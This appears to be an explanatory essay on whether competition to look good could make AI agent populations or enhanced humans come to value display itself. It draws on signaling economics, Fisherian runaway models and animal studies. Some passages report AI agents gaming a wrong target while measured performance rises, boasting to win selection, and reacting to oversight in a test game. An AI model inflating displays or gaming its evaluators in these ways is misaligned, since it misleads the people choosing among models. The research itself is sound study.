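# Competitive signaling and value drift in populations of AI agents and enhanced humans

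## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Competitive signaling is the effort agents put into looking good to whoever will choose among them. Biologists study it in courtship, economists in hiring and luxury spending, and computer scientists, more recently, in markets where AI programs sell to one another. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent or a population pursues for its own sake, rather than a change of tactics. The question is whether competition to look good, over many rounds of choosing and copying, could leave a population of AI agents or enhanced humans caring about display itself, harming themselves or others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, has discussed what would happen to flamboyant display in a population of evolving artificial minds.

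Suppose ten sellers offer similar programs for looking up prices in online shops, and buyers see only a short description of each. After every round, the sellers learn whose program sold most, and several rewrite their own descriptions to resemble the winner's. This spreads accuracy if the winner won by being accurate, but if it won by sounding impressive, the descriptions become more impressive while the programs work no better. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a similar market in *Toolflation*, using real data tools and language-model agents as sellers and buyers. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is such a model set up to act over several steps, with instructions, tools and sometimes a memory.

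### Signals, displays and choosers

A signal is anything an agent does or shows that changes how others judge it. A display is an observable trait or behavior that an agent uses to try to get chosen. A job applicant's pressed suit is a display. A coffee stain on the applicant's shirt is a signal, because it affects the interviewer's opinion, but it isn't a display, because the applicant isn't using it to get hired. The chooser is whoever selects among these agents: a mate, a buyer, a voter, an employer, a user, or a language model that grades other models' work. A taste is the chooser's preference for one display over another, such as a buyer's preference for long lists of features.

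Cheap talk is a claim that uses none of the speaker's resources and that the chooser cannot check. Whether it carries any information depends on what the speaker wants. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a hiring game. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm considers both equally likely and must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, whether high or low, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally wants it too, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. It then gives her the undemanding job, which at even odds has an expected value to the firm of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job.

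With the same payoffs, moving from the undemanding job to the demanding one is worth 2 to an able Sally and 1 to a less able one. If a certificate takes 1.5 worth of effort to earn, only the able Sally will earn it, so the firm can trust the certificate even if the course taught nothing. She gains only 0.5 after that effort, but would gain 2 if the firm could observe her ability directly. The certificate is a costly signal: it uses up resources, and it may be believable because a weaker agent could not spare them. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring and has to judge by education and other visible characteristics.

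A positional good is a good whose worth to its owner depends on having more or better than others have. Frank (2005) illustrates this with two choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people say they would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than in a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than leisure, and Frank argues that this difference leads to welfare losses. People shift resources toward the good where rank counts more, but everyone else does the same, so the ranking stays roughly where it was. If rank counted equally for both goods, a bigger house would improve a person's position no more than a shorter vacation would worsen it.

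### Selection

Competition alone does not make a population evolve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing is able to adapt, from selection pressure, which shapes what a population becomes. Selection is the process by which agents, markets or environments copy or keep some variants more than others because of their traits. It requires variation (the agents differ), heredity (copies resemble their originals) and differential copying (some variants leave more copies than others). The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and they do not depend on genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents.

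*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can change how agents behave even in a simple setup. In the experiment, twenty agents, all running the same model, solved arithmetic problems for pay. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing text that a language model receives before it starts work, which typically states a role, a task and some rules. Agents that went bankrupt dropped out, and reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced them. In a market that charged agents for every word fragment they produced and did not penalize wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so the rewording by itself does not explain the decline.

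No agent in that market knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, and each kept the prompt it started with. The population changed because its membership changed. Values can drift in the same way. Concern for display can spread through a population because the agents that care about it leave more copies, even if no single agent changes its mind.

### Tactic, habit and value

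Suppose the ten sellers' descriptions do grow more boastful. A seller may boast as a tactic, because boasting brings in sales and sales are still what it wants. It may also boast out of a stable habit, having written many listings that way. Display has become a value only if the seller now wants an impressive listing for its own sake and would keep polishing one that no longer brought in customers.

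A single observation of behavior doesn't show whether someone values a thing as an end or as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may be eating them for her health. The paper also shows that in some environments, an AI system that mistakes a person's means for her ends produces outcomes she would hate.

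Psychologists have long claimed that means can turn into ends. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) described a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker, and still longed for the sea. He also described a workman who could not do a slipshod job even when careful work put him at an economic disadvantage. Good clothes and cosmetics, he suggested, may first interest a person for sexual reasons and then hold that interest for life, long after the original motive has gone. Allport drew these examples from everyday life and explained them by the same principle as babies who keep dropping spoons and rats that run a learned path after eating their fill. That principle is too broad for the present question, because behavior that outlasts its reward, as the rats' does, may reflect a habit rather than a value.

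Psychologists have a standard test to tell purposeful action from habit, called the devaluation test, in which they make the reward worthless and see whether the behavior stops. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavored drink got 45 minutes of free access to that drink before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed less, which suggests they had been pressing to get the drink, since a mouse acting from habit would have kept pressing.

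The test needs a second step when applied to display, because both a habit and a value would persist after display stopped bringing sales. The second step is to observe how the agent behaves when its old routine no longer fits and display requires a sacrifice.

| | The agent knows that display no longer wins anything | A new setting, where the old routine does not fit and display has a price |
|---|---|---|
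| Tactic | Display stops or shrinks | Display appears only if it pays there |
| Habit | Display goes on for a while, in familiar circumstances | Display is mostly absent |
| Value | Display goes on | The agent finds new ways to display and bears the cost |

The word "knows" matters here. Earlier experimenters fed people one snack until they were sick of it, found that many kept pressing keys to earn it, and concluded that habits form within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of those people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They used money instead and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Habit-like pressing was much rarer among their 107 participants, and it was most common among those for whom the devaluation had failed or who had misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, an AI seller that keeps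 boasting after an experimenter has switched off its sales might still be working for some reward, such as a good grade from whoever reads the transcript.

The test has given mixed results with language models. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a game in which models could lose computing hardware or come under oversight. The experimenters removed the future rounds that would have given a model a practical reason to mind either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became less averse to losing hardware, as expected if the aversion was tactical, but more sensitive to oversight. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a model move through a maze in which a key opened a door, and then removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went toward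 it. This could reflect a liking for keys, a habit left over from text about games in which keys matter, or distraction. Arghal and colleagues hold that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents, and that researchers have to examine a model's internal workings alongside its behavior.

Published figures for "value drift" often rest on a looser standard. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) has models play characters with assigned values, and compares the position a character takes in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By the strict measure, 1.9% of characters drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. These rates measure how steadily a model plays a part, and don't show whether anything lasting has changed in what the model pursues. The study's other finding is more relevant to populations, because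 it shows that the overall distribution of values in the simulated society was distorted even where few individuals had moved much.

### Four conditions

For competition to push a population toward caring about display, four things have to hold in that population at the same time.

1. Choosers select on displays, and not only on results they can check.
2. Others copy what the choosers favored, so that it becomes more common.
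3. The display is costly, to the agent or to someone else, and has no firm tie to real quality.
4. The change reaches the agents' values and does not stop at their tactics.

Evidence, whether from guppies or deployed chatbots, counts for or against the hypothesis only as far as it bears on one of these. Sally's certificate is costly but fails the test on quality, because it sorts the able from the less able. An extra boast in a product listing is almost the opposite. It takes a language model almost no compute to write, so any cost falls on the buyer who ends up with the wrong tool.

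A population that meets every condition except the one about values can still be wasteful and unpleasant to deal with, but the remedy is fairly simple. If the choosers change what they reward, agents that display for gain will stop. Agents that value display itself would keep displaying and use their own resources to do it, which is why the condition about values matters so much.

The list does not require tastes to change. When they do change, a taste and the display it favors can make each other more extreme. Biologists call this feedback runaway selection. A damping mechanism is anything that slows, caps or reverses the growth of displays, such as a buyer trying the product before paying.

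### How copying works in the two populations

An AI model's dispositions are stored mainly in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Weights can be copied exactly, and one model can run as millions of instances. Hammond and colleagues compare training a single model to the growth of one organism, and compare evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates the consumers' choices. Each of 512 users runs an assistant defined by its model and an attitude written into its prompt. A user compares earnings with a random peer and may switch to that peer's model and attitude. The probability of switching follows an S-shaped curve, rising as the peer's earnings increase relative to the user's. One parameter sets the curve's steepness,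 and so how strongly success attracts imitators.

Copying can also involve what surrounds a model's weights, such as its prompt or memory. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents inherited only prompts. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated stock traders that build up a library of strategies as they trade, and other agents whose makers change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Those changes persist when someone swaps the prompt or wipes the memory. Text that today's models write can also end up in later models' training data, which is a slower route.

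Agents also influence one another while they work. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how far one agent's stated values move when those of the agents around it change. With the small model Qwen3-8B, "Preserving Public Image" moved easily and "True Friendship" did not. These results seem to give only mixed support to a hypothesis about display, because "Social Power", which also concerns standing, moved little too.

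These channels differ in how deeply they change an agent. If a boastful prompt spreads through a market, the deployed agents may well pursue display for its own sake, but their owners can undo this by deleting a paragraph. A change in the weights is harder to find and reverse. Experiments in which only prompts evolve can therefore show that copying happens, but they provide little evidence about what the underlying model values.

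AI agents are also unusual in how fast they can adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Under Darwinian evolution, behavior is fixed at birth, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents pass on what they have learned, which removes that bottleneck. Agent-directed evolution, in which agents also generate variants of themselves and keep the best, is faster still, provided learning works well enough. Lo and Zhao also prove that when the agents measure "best" against the wrong target, more searching leads them to the wrong behavior sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Agents have a wrong target of this kind when whoever chooses among them can see only their displays.

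Enhancement means using drugs, surgery, devices or genetic choice to raise a trait above what a person would otherwise have. Most enhancements spread when people buy them. Rivals who notice an athlete's drug-built muscle can buy the same drug, though the athlete's children do not inherit the muscle. People learn from their culture which bodies, schools or accents to admire, and how much to admire them. Embryo selection adds biological inheritance. Parents who conceive through in vitro fertilization compare the genetic predictions for several embryos and choose one to implant, and the child can later pass on the chosen variants. Although the embryo displays nothing to anyone, its parents choose partly by guessing what future employers and partners will like.

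The hypothesis is therefore vulnerable at different points in the two populations. Allport's examples suggest that people can come to love what they first did for gain, but each genetic step takes a generation, so any fast change has to come through purchase and culture. AI agents can copy one another exactly and within seconds, but nobody yet has a settled way to test whether they meet the condition about values.

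## Runaway selection: the model and its tests in animals

Charles Darwin explained burdensome ornaments such as the peacock's tail by female choice. He did not explain why females should keep preferring a long tail if it shortens a male's life, especially in species where the father contributes only sperm. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher with an answer, which he sketched in 1915 and developed in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In the book, he used the word "runaway" for an ornament that evolves faster and faster.

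Suppose some peahens already prefer longer tails, for whatever reason. Long-tailed males then father more chicks, and tails get longer. The preference also spreads, but indirectly. A hen that strongly prefers long tails usually mates with a long-tailed male, so her chicks tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference, though only sons grow the tail and only daughters show the preference. These genes therefore occur together more often than they would by chance, and when selection makes the tail genes more common, the preference genes become more common too. The stronger preference then favors even longer tails.

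The argument works for arbitrary displays. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012) point out in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* that an ornament that evolved this way need not indicate any quality in its bearer. The genes for taste and display need not be on the same chromosome, since mating keeps bringing them together.

A hen in Fisher's argument doesn't calculate that attractive sons will give her more grandchildren. She simply likes long tails, and her granddaughters like them more. What changes over the generations is therefore a preference and not a tactic, which makes runaway selection a candidate mechanism for value drift among choosers. (Biologists measure preference by which male a female approaches or mates with, so their data can't separate a value from a habit.)

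### Kirkpatrick's and Lande's models

Fisher's argument met with skepticism for decades because it predicted a large effect from a statistical association that nobody had put into workable equations. Two biologists independently wrote those equations around 1980. One of them, Mark Kirkpatrick, was a graduate student at the time. He later told Hari Sridhar, in *Revisiting Kirkpatrick 1982* (2020), that 98% of the mathematics was high-school algebra, "just a lot of it".

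Kirkpatrick's model has two genes. One gives males an ornament that lowers their survival, and the other makes females prefer ornamented males instead of mating at random. The ornament gene has frequency t, and the preference gene has frequency p. In each generation, t changes by ½t(1 − t)A and p by ½DA. A is the net effect of selection on the ornament, its mating advantage minus its survival disadvantage. D measures how much more often the two genes occur together than chance would predict. The preference doesn't affect how many offspring a female raises, so p changes only if D differs from zero. If D starts at zero, it becomes positive as choosy females mate with ornamented males, and the preference then spreads along with the ornament.

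In this model, a population eventually loses the ornament, has it in every male, or stops somewhere on a line of equilibria. The line is every combination of t and p at which the mating advantage of ornamented males exactly offsets their lower survival. Selection pushes a population back to the line if it leaves, but doesn't hold it at any one point, so chance can move it along the line.

Fisher assumed that the preference needed some advantage to get started. Kirkpatrick's model showed that it didn't, and that a preference could keep a harmful ornament in the population without benefiting the females that prefer it. Kirkpatrick told Sridhar that many behavioral ecologists still find this hard to accept. He also described a preference that does females no harm as a null hypothesis, a baseline for comparison that need not be true of any species. He said he had become more open to the idea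 that choosy females gain good genes for their offspring.

Mead and Arnold (2004) note in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that the two-gene model cannot produce a full runaway, because the process stops once every male has the ornament. Lande (1981), in *Models of Speciation by Sexual Selection on Polygenic Traits*, removed this limit by treating display and taste as continuous traits, like height, influenced by many genes. In his model, the outcome depends critically on the population's genetic variation and starting point.

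### A worked example

A simplified version of Lande's model shows where the tipping point lies. Let z be the average size of the display, measured from the size that is best for survival, and let y be the average strength of the taste, measured from indifference. A stronger taste raises the mating advantage of a big display at rate a. A bigger display raises the survival penalty for growing it further at rate c. Net selection on the display is then

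u = ay − cz

Two more quantities describe inheritance. G is the heritable variance of the display, which is how much males differ for genetic reasons. B is the covariance of display with taste, and is positive when the families with the showiest sons also have the choosiest daughters. In each generation,

change in z = Gu/2

change in y = Bu/2

The factors of one half appear because only males show the display, so selection acts on one parent in each pair. Selection does not act on the taste directly, so the taste changes only because B ties it to the display.

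To find out whether the process speeds up or slows down, put both changes into the formula for u:

change in u = a(Bu/2) − c(Gu/2) = (aB − cG)u/2

If aB is less than cG, u shrinks toward zero and the population settles on a line of equilibria, where ay = cz. If aB is greater than cG, u grows and the population runs away. Here aB is the mating advantage added as taste follows display, and cG is the survival penalty added as displays get bigger. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives Lande's condition in an equivalent form, in which B/G times the strength of sexual selection must exceed the strength of natural selection.

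If G = 1, a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the tipping point lies at B = 0.5. A population that starts with no exaggeration (z = 0) and a mild taste (y = 1) has an initial u of 0.4.

| | Generation | Display z | Taste y | Net selection u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.3 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| | 50 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| | End state | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B = 0.7 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| | 50 | 30.5 | 22.4 | 2.84 |
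| | End state | None | None | None |

u shrinks by 4% a generation when B = 0.3, but when B = 0.7 it grows by 4% a generation and is about seven times as large after 50 generations. The two populations look similar at generation 10, so researchers running a short study could easily mistake one for the other.

The stable population also ends up with a display that reduces survival, five units beyond the best size, and with a taste two and a half times as strong as at the start. Mead and Arnold count about 20 models in this family and report that both outcomes occur in every one, that either can exaggerate a display, and that the stable outcome may be more common in nature because it needs less extreme genetic values. If display and taste vary equally, B = 0.7 corresponds to a genetic correlation of 0.7, which is very high. But the threshold for runaway also depends on how much the display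 reduces survival relative to its appeal. With a = 1 and c = 0.05, any B above 0.05 produces runaway.

Nothing in the equations stops a runaway, but something would in a real population. In the simulations of *Evolution of female multiple mating*, displays and preferences that carried no penalty grew together in run after run until they reached a limit built into the program. In nature, a display's harm to survival can rise faster than linearly as the display grows. Choice also reduces the variation among males, and *Beauty beacon* (2023) points out that when all males look alike, females have nothing left to choose between. G and B can therefore change during the process. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* simulated this by letting the genetic values evolve for 10,000 generations and checking them against Lande's condition for a runaway. Under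 one rule for how females choose, no run met the condition at any point.

### When choosing has a cost

The example assumes that a choosy female pays nothing for her choosiness. In practice, she may meet predators while she compares males, or end up without a mate. Let H be the heritable variance of taste and k the strength of selection against it. The change in taste becomes

change in y = Bu/2 − Hky/2

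The line of equilibria now collapses to a single point, y = z = 0, where nobody is choosy and no display is exaggerated. The display stops changing only when u = 0. At u = 0 the taste still shrinks by Hky/2, which is zero only when y = 0. When y = 0, u can be zero only if z = 0.

The threshold for leaving that point is also higher. The display damps its own growth at rate cG/2, while the taste reinforces its own growth at rate aB/2 and loses Hk/2 to the cost of choosing. If changes per generation are small, departures from the point grow only if

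aB > cG + Hk

With H = 1 and k = 0.1, the required B rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the population with B = 0.7 no longer runs away. (Through the covariance, selection against choosing also acts on the display, but including this effect doesn't change the threshold.) In the population with B = 0.3, even k = 0.01 eventually removes all exaggeration, at a rate that settles at about 2% a generation.

Day (2000) recounts in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences* that in the standard models any cost of choosing, however small, eliminated both the preference and the exaggerated display. This result damaged Fisher's theory for a time, and Mead and Arnold report that it caused interest in the models to wane.

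Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee (1991) showed in *The Evolution of Costly Mate Preferences* that biased mutation can maintain a costly preference. Mutations that affect a complicated ornament are more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Suppose mutation reduces the average display by v in each generation. The display can hold steady only if selection raises it by the same amount, so u has to stay at 2v/G instead of falling to zero. Through the covariance, this selection also pushes the taste up by Bu/2 each generation, which can offset the cost of choosing. With B = 0.3, k = 0.01 and v = 0.02, the example settles at a taste of 1.2 and a display of 2.2. Choosy females make up for the cost by having sons whose ornaments are less spoiled than average. A mutation bias toward bigger displays would push the taste down instead.

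Day found a second way, in which the male form that survives best differs from place to place. Migrants with smaller ornaments then keep arriving and have much the same effect as harmful mutations. Kuijper and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which display and choice both reduce fitness only slightly, and taste and display rise and fall in endless cycles, each following the other. Just above the higher threshold, the simplified equations also produce swings instead of a steady climb, and these swings widen over time. A population like this, measured during an upswing, would appear to be in a runaway.

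Females with unattractive mates may also produce mostly daughters, which avoids having sons who would lose the competition for mates. Kuijper and colleagues report a model by Fawcett and colleagues (2011) in which this bias toward daughters removes the advantage of choosing attractive males and ends sexual selection.

### Do taste and display travel together?

If the models are right, selection on the display alone should change the taste. Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, tested this on a stalk-eyed fly, *Cyrtodiopsis dalmanni*, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. They bred some lines for males with wide eye spans relative to body size and others for males with narrow ones. After 13 generations, females from the wide-span lines and from an unselected population preferred wide-eyed males, but females from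 the narrow-span lines preferred narrow-eyed ones. Because the selection was only on males' eye span, the difference in female preference is good evidence that B was above zero.

It doesn't show that B was large enough for a runaway. Wilkinson and Reillo also looked for signs that choosing mates reduced wild females' survival or fertility, and found none. The absence of such harm would favor Fisher's process. But eye span may not be an arbitrary display, because a female that picks a wide-eyed male may get something useful besides attractive sons. Some males carry a "selfish" X chromosome that gets into more than its fair share of their offspring, so they father mostly daughters. *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality* (Wilkinson, Presgraves and Crymes, 1998) linked the ornament to genes that suppress this effect.

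Across species, the genetic link between taste and display looks weak. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (Greenfield et al., 2014) combined the published estimates and found a significant positive genetic correlation in fewer than 20% of species, with a weighted average that was only slightly positive. No thorough study that included several subgroups found a significant correlation. *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* reports a positive correlation between male attractiveness and female choosiness in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* reports correlations in *Drosophila simulans* that were consistently positive but never significant.

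Sharma, Wilson and Hosken replied in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) that most of these studies were too small to detect the correlation. A researcher needs about 780 independent pairs of measurements for an 80% chance of detecting even an ordinary correlation of 0.1, and genetic correlations are harder to estimate because the data points are families. The null results therefore don't show that B is zero, but they do make values like 0.7 look unusual. That leaves the runaway most plausible where displays do little harm to their bearers relative to their appeal and choosing does almost no harm to the chooser.

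Selection on one part of a display can change other parts instead. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, mated some female crickets to males they preferred and others to males picked at random. Females strongly favored males that spent more time calling, yet over the experiment calling time did not increase, while volume and chirp rate changed. Because a display usually has many parts, a single-trait equation may fail to predict how it evolves, even when preference is strong.

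### Attractive sons

Fisher's process also requires attractive fathers to have attractive sons. Prokop and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Meta-Analysis Suggests Choosy Females Get Sexy Sons More Than "Good Genes"*, which combines 315 estimates from 90 studies of 55 species. They measured how strongly males' sexual traits were associated with their offspring's traits, using a transformed correlation for which 0.10 is small, 0.31 medium and 0.55 large. The association was 0.42 for sexually selected traits and 0.006 for life-history traits such as survival, growth and reproduction.

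The contrast favors Fisher's account over the idea that females choose males for genes that help offspring survive, but less strongly than it appears to from the two numbers alone. An earlier meta-analysis by Møller and Alatalo (1999) found a correlation of 0.122 between fathers' attractiveness and offspring survival, which lies within Prokop and colleagues' interval for survival of about −0.24 to 0.26. Attractive males' offspring also scored higher on physiological traits such as immune function and condition. Females often invest more in the offspring of attractive mates, which could make sons attractive even if their father's genes contributed nothing. Only two of the studies that ruled this out measured sexual traits in sons, too few for a conclusion.

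The fact that attractive fathers have attractive sons is also better evidence about G than about B. A runaway requires heritable attractiveness, but in the example a larger G with the same B makes a runaway less likely, because displays then reach their survival limit before taste can catch up.

### Do displays endanger a species?

Mating displays may harm a population whether or not they evolved through runaway selection. Resources used to compete for mates are not available for survival, which could leave a species more vulnerable when conditions change. But if winning mates depends on general health, competition can instead strengthen the population by removing harmful mutations.

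The clearest evidence of harm comes from ostracods, tiny crustaceans with two-part shells. In most fossil species, nobody can tell males from females, but in one ostracod group the males have longer shells, which make room for a large sperm pump. The shape of these fossils therefore shows how much the males invested in reproduction. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) found that estimated extinction rates were ten times higher in the species with the highest male investment than in those with the lowest. The study covered 93 species that lived in what is now eastern Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago, according to a summary by Nature Asia. *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) found that ostracods also shifted away from high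 male investment across a mass extinction, mostly through evolution within the genera that survived.

A sperm pump is not a display in the sense defined earlier, since it works even if no female sees it. The ostracods show what devoting a lot of resources to reproductive competition may do to a species, but applying this to ornaments requires a further inference. The comparison is also observational, so some other difference between the species could account for part of the gap.

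Experiments with flour beetles suggest instead that sexual selection can protect populations from extinction. In *Sexual Selection Protects Against Extinction* (2015), Lumley and colleagues kept beetle populations under strong or weak sexual selection for many generations and then inbred them. Families from the strongly selected populations survived the inbreeding longer. In *Lineages evolved under stronger sexual selection show superior ability to invade* (2018), Godwin, Spurgin and colleagues found that beetles from strongly selected populations were also better at taking over rival populations of the same species. In *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* (2026), Pointer, Nash and colleagues sequenced the genomes of experimentally evolved beetles. Populations under stronger sexual selection carried fewer harmful mutations, which is the likely reason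 for these advantages, and the number of those mutations predicted a population's risk of extinction.

The two sets of results may both be right. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* reports that female flour beetles prefer males that have not been under stress. Their preference therefore has some connection to real quality, and competition should help when it does. The beetles also lived in laboratories, where food and climate changed little, while the ostracods had to cope with any changes in the Late Cretaceous seas.

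### Runaway without mating

In *Sexual Selection, Social Competition, and Evolution* (1979), the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued that contests over food, territory and rank can exaggerate animals' displays, just as courtship does. She called the broader process social selection and treated sexual selection as one form of it. Rivals' reactions to a display matter in these contests in the same way that mates' reactions matter in courtship. Because each animal has to outdo the others, there is no natural point at which a display is impressive enough.

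*Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* models a version of this idea mathematically. When two males meet, how aggressively each behaves depends on the size of his signal relative to his opponent's, and females do not choose between them. Body size, or some other measure of ability or willingness to fight, has the role that female taste has in Lande's model. The result is again a line of equilibria, which can be stable or unstable depending on the genetics.

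The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied social selection to people in *Runaway Social Selection for Displays of Partner Value and Altruism* (2007). People choose friends, allies and trading partners as well as mates, and they benefit greatly from being chosen by a good partner. Nesse proposed that this favors both people who display generosity and resources and people who are good at picking such partners. Generous people end up with generous partners, which links the display to the preference for it, much as mating does. In this version, the runaway display may be kindness. A population could come to value generosity for its own sake because generous people got chosen, and its members might be better off for it, though some would give so much that it harmed them. Nesse offered this as a hypothesis about human evolution, and the animal experiments on mating don't test it.

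In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled runaway selection without genes. People in their model learn by copying others, and they use a visible marker of success to decide whom to copy. If a community admires men who grow large yams, young people copy both those men's growing methods and their opinion that large yams deserve admiration. The preference for large yams becomes linked to the practice of growing them, because learners get both from the same person. Yam size can then increase well past the point where it is a useful indicator of farming skill. Boyd and Richerson pointed to the island of Pohnpei in the western Pacific, where men competed for prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts.

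Cultural copying is faster than genetic inheritance, but it doesn't always favor a runaway. It favors novelty and excess when learners copy prestigious individuals. However, Kuijper and colleagues note that learners often copy whatever is most common, as when songbirds imitate the songs around them or guppies copy one another's choice of mates. A rare new display then has trouble getting established, and the population may stay with whichever variant happened to be common at the start.

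A female's preferences may also change within her lifetime. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* models females that adjust their choices to the males around them. As male displays change, so do the preferences females form, and this feedback can start or strengthen Fisher's process without a genetic link between display and preference. If this feedback is common in nature, the weak correlations that Greenfield and colleagues found would count less against runaway selection.

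### What could replace the genetic link

None of these models describes AI agents, so what follows is an inference from their structure. B measures whether copying a successful displayer also copies a taste for its display. In the market with ten sellers of price-checking programs, B is zero if the buyers are people whose tastes stay the same whatever the sellers do. Listings then become more boastful only until further boasting would cost more than it brings in.

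B would be positive if the same agents both sold and bought, and if copying a successful agent meant copying all of it. An agent that writes grand listings may also prefer them as a buyer, since the same weights or prompt produce both behaviors. Each copy then adds both a seller with that style and a buyer who prefers it. Separate agents built on models from one family could be linked in the same way if they share preferences. Learning from prestigious agents, as in the yam example, would also make B positive if the learner adopts the successful agent's standards along with its style.

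The other terms carry over too. The halves in the equations disappear because a copied agent has one parent and can show both traits, which doubles the speed but doesn't change the threshold. The cost terms make a bigger difference. Boasts take almost no effort to write, so c is close to zero, and any positive B is then enough for a runaway unless choosing badly is penalized. Even if B were zero, a display with no cost would keep growing by the same amount each round as long as the taste lasted and copying kept producing new variants. The cost of choosing, k, would depend on whether buyers who fall for empty boasts lose money and get copied less. If someone else bears the loss, as when an agent shops with its user's money and nobody checks the result, k would also be near zero.

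To estimate B directly, an experimenter could record how boastfully each agent in a market describes its own product and how strongly it favors boastful descriptions when it buys. She could then check whether the two are correlated among the agents that others copy.

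## When signals stay honest, inflate or get replaced

Competition to be chosen can end in several ways besides runaway selection. Displays may settle at a level that gives choosers accurate information, or inflate until nobody believes them. They may use up most of what the winner gains, or be replaced by new ones every few generations. Economists and biologists have models of each outcome, and the models differ in how much they predict agents will waste.

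### Costly signals that stay honest

The main example in *Job Market Signaling* has two kinds of worker, one whose work is worth 1 to an employer and one whose work is worth 2. Schooling doesn't make either more productive, but the less productive worker gives up e in effort and money to get e units of it, while the more productive worker gives up only e/2. The employer cannot observe productivity, so she pays 2 to anyone with at least e units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

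Less productive workers stay out of school if 1 > 2 − e, so e must be above 1. More productive workers attend if 2 − e/2 > 1, so e must be below 2. Any requirement e between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's experience confirms her rule.

The waste is e/2 per able worker, which is at least 0.5 and approaches 1, the whole pay difference, as the requirement approaches 2. A requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than 1.1 does. But an employer who requires 1.9 sees only that her graduates are productive, so she has no evidence that she could require less. Spence adds that if employers can tell two groups apart, such as men and women, the groups may face different requirements indefinitely, even if equally productive.

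Without any schooling, the employer would pay everyone the average product. If 70 of 100 workers are able, that is 1.7. Under the lowest schooling requirement that separates the two groups, able workers keep 1.5 after paying for school and the others earn 1, so everyone is worse off and schooling has used up 35 units. If only 20 are able, the average is 1.2, so with schooling the able gain 0.3 each and the others lose 0.2. Able workers prefer the market without schooling whenever they make up more than half the population, but none of them can create it alone, because an able worker who skips school earns 1. Sorting has no benefit in this example, though Spence notes that it can when it puts people in the right jobs, as Sally's certificate did.

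A schooling requirement can also persist without separating able workers from the rest. Suppose the employer believes that people without schooling are unproductive and that people with it are a mixture. If 70 of 100 workers are able, everyone will meet any requirement below 0.7. The employer then learns nothing from the requirement, and because nobody skips school, nothing corrects her belief about people who do. A requirement just below 0.7 costs the workers about 45 units in total, more than the 35 that informative schooling would cost.

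A signal separates the two kinds of worker only if it costs them different amounts. If both paid e, no requirement would work, because it would have to be above 1 to keep out the less productive workers and below 1 to attract the more productive ones. Among AI sellers, polished product listings probably don't separate good programs from bad ones, since a language model can write a listing about as easily for either.

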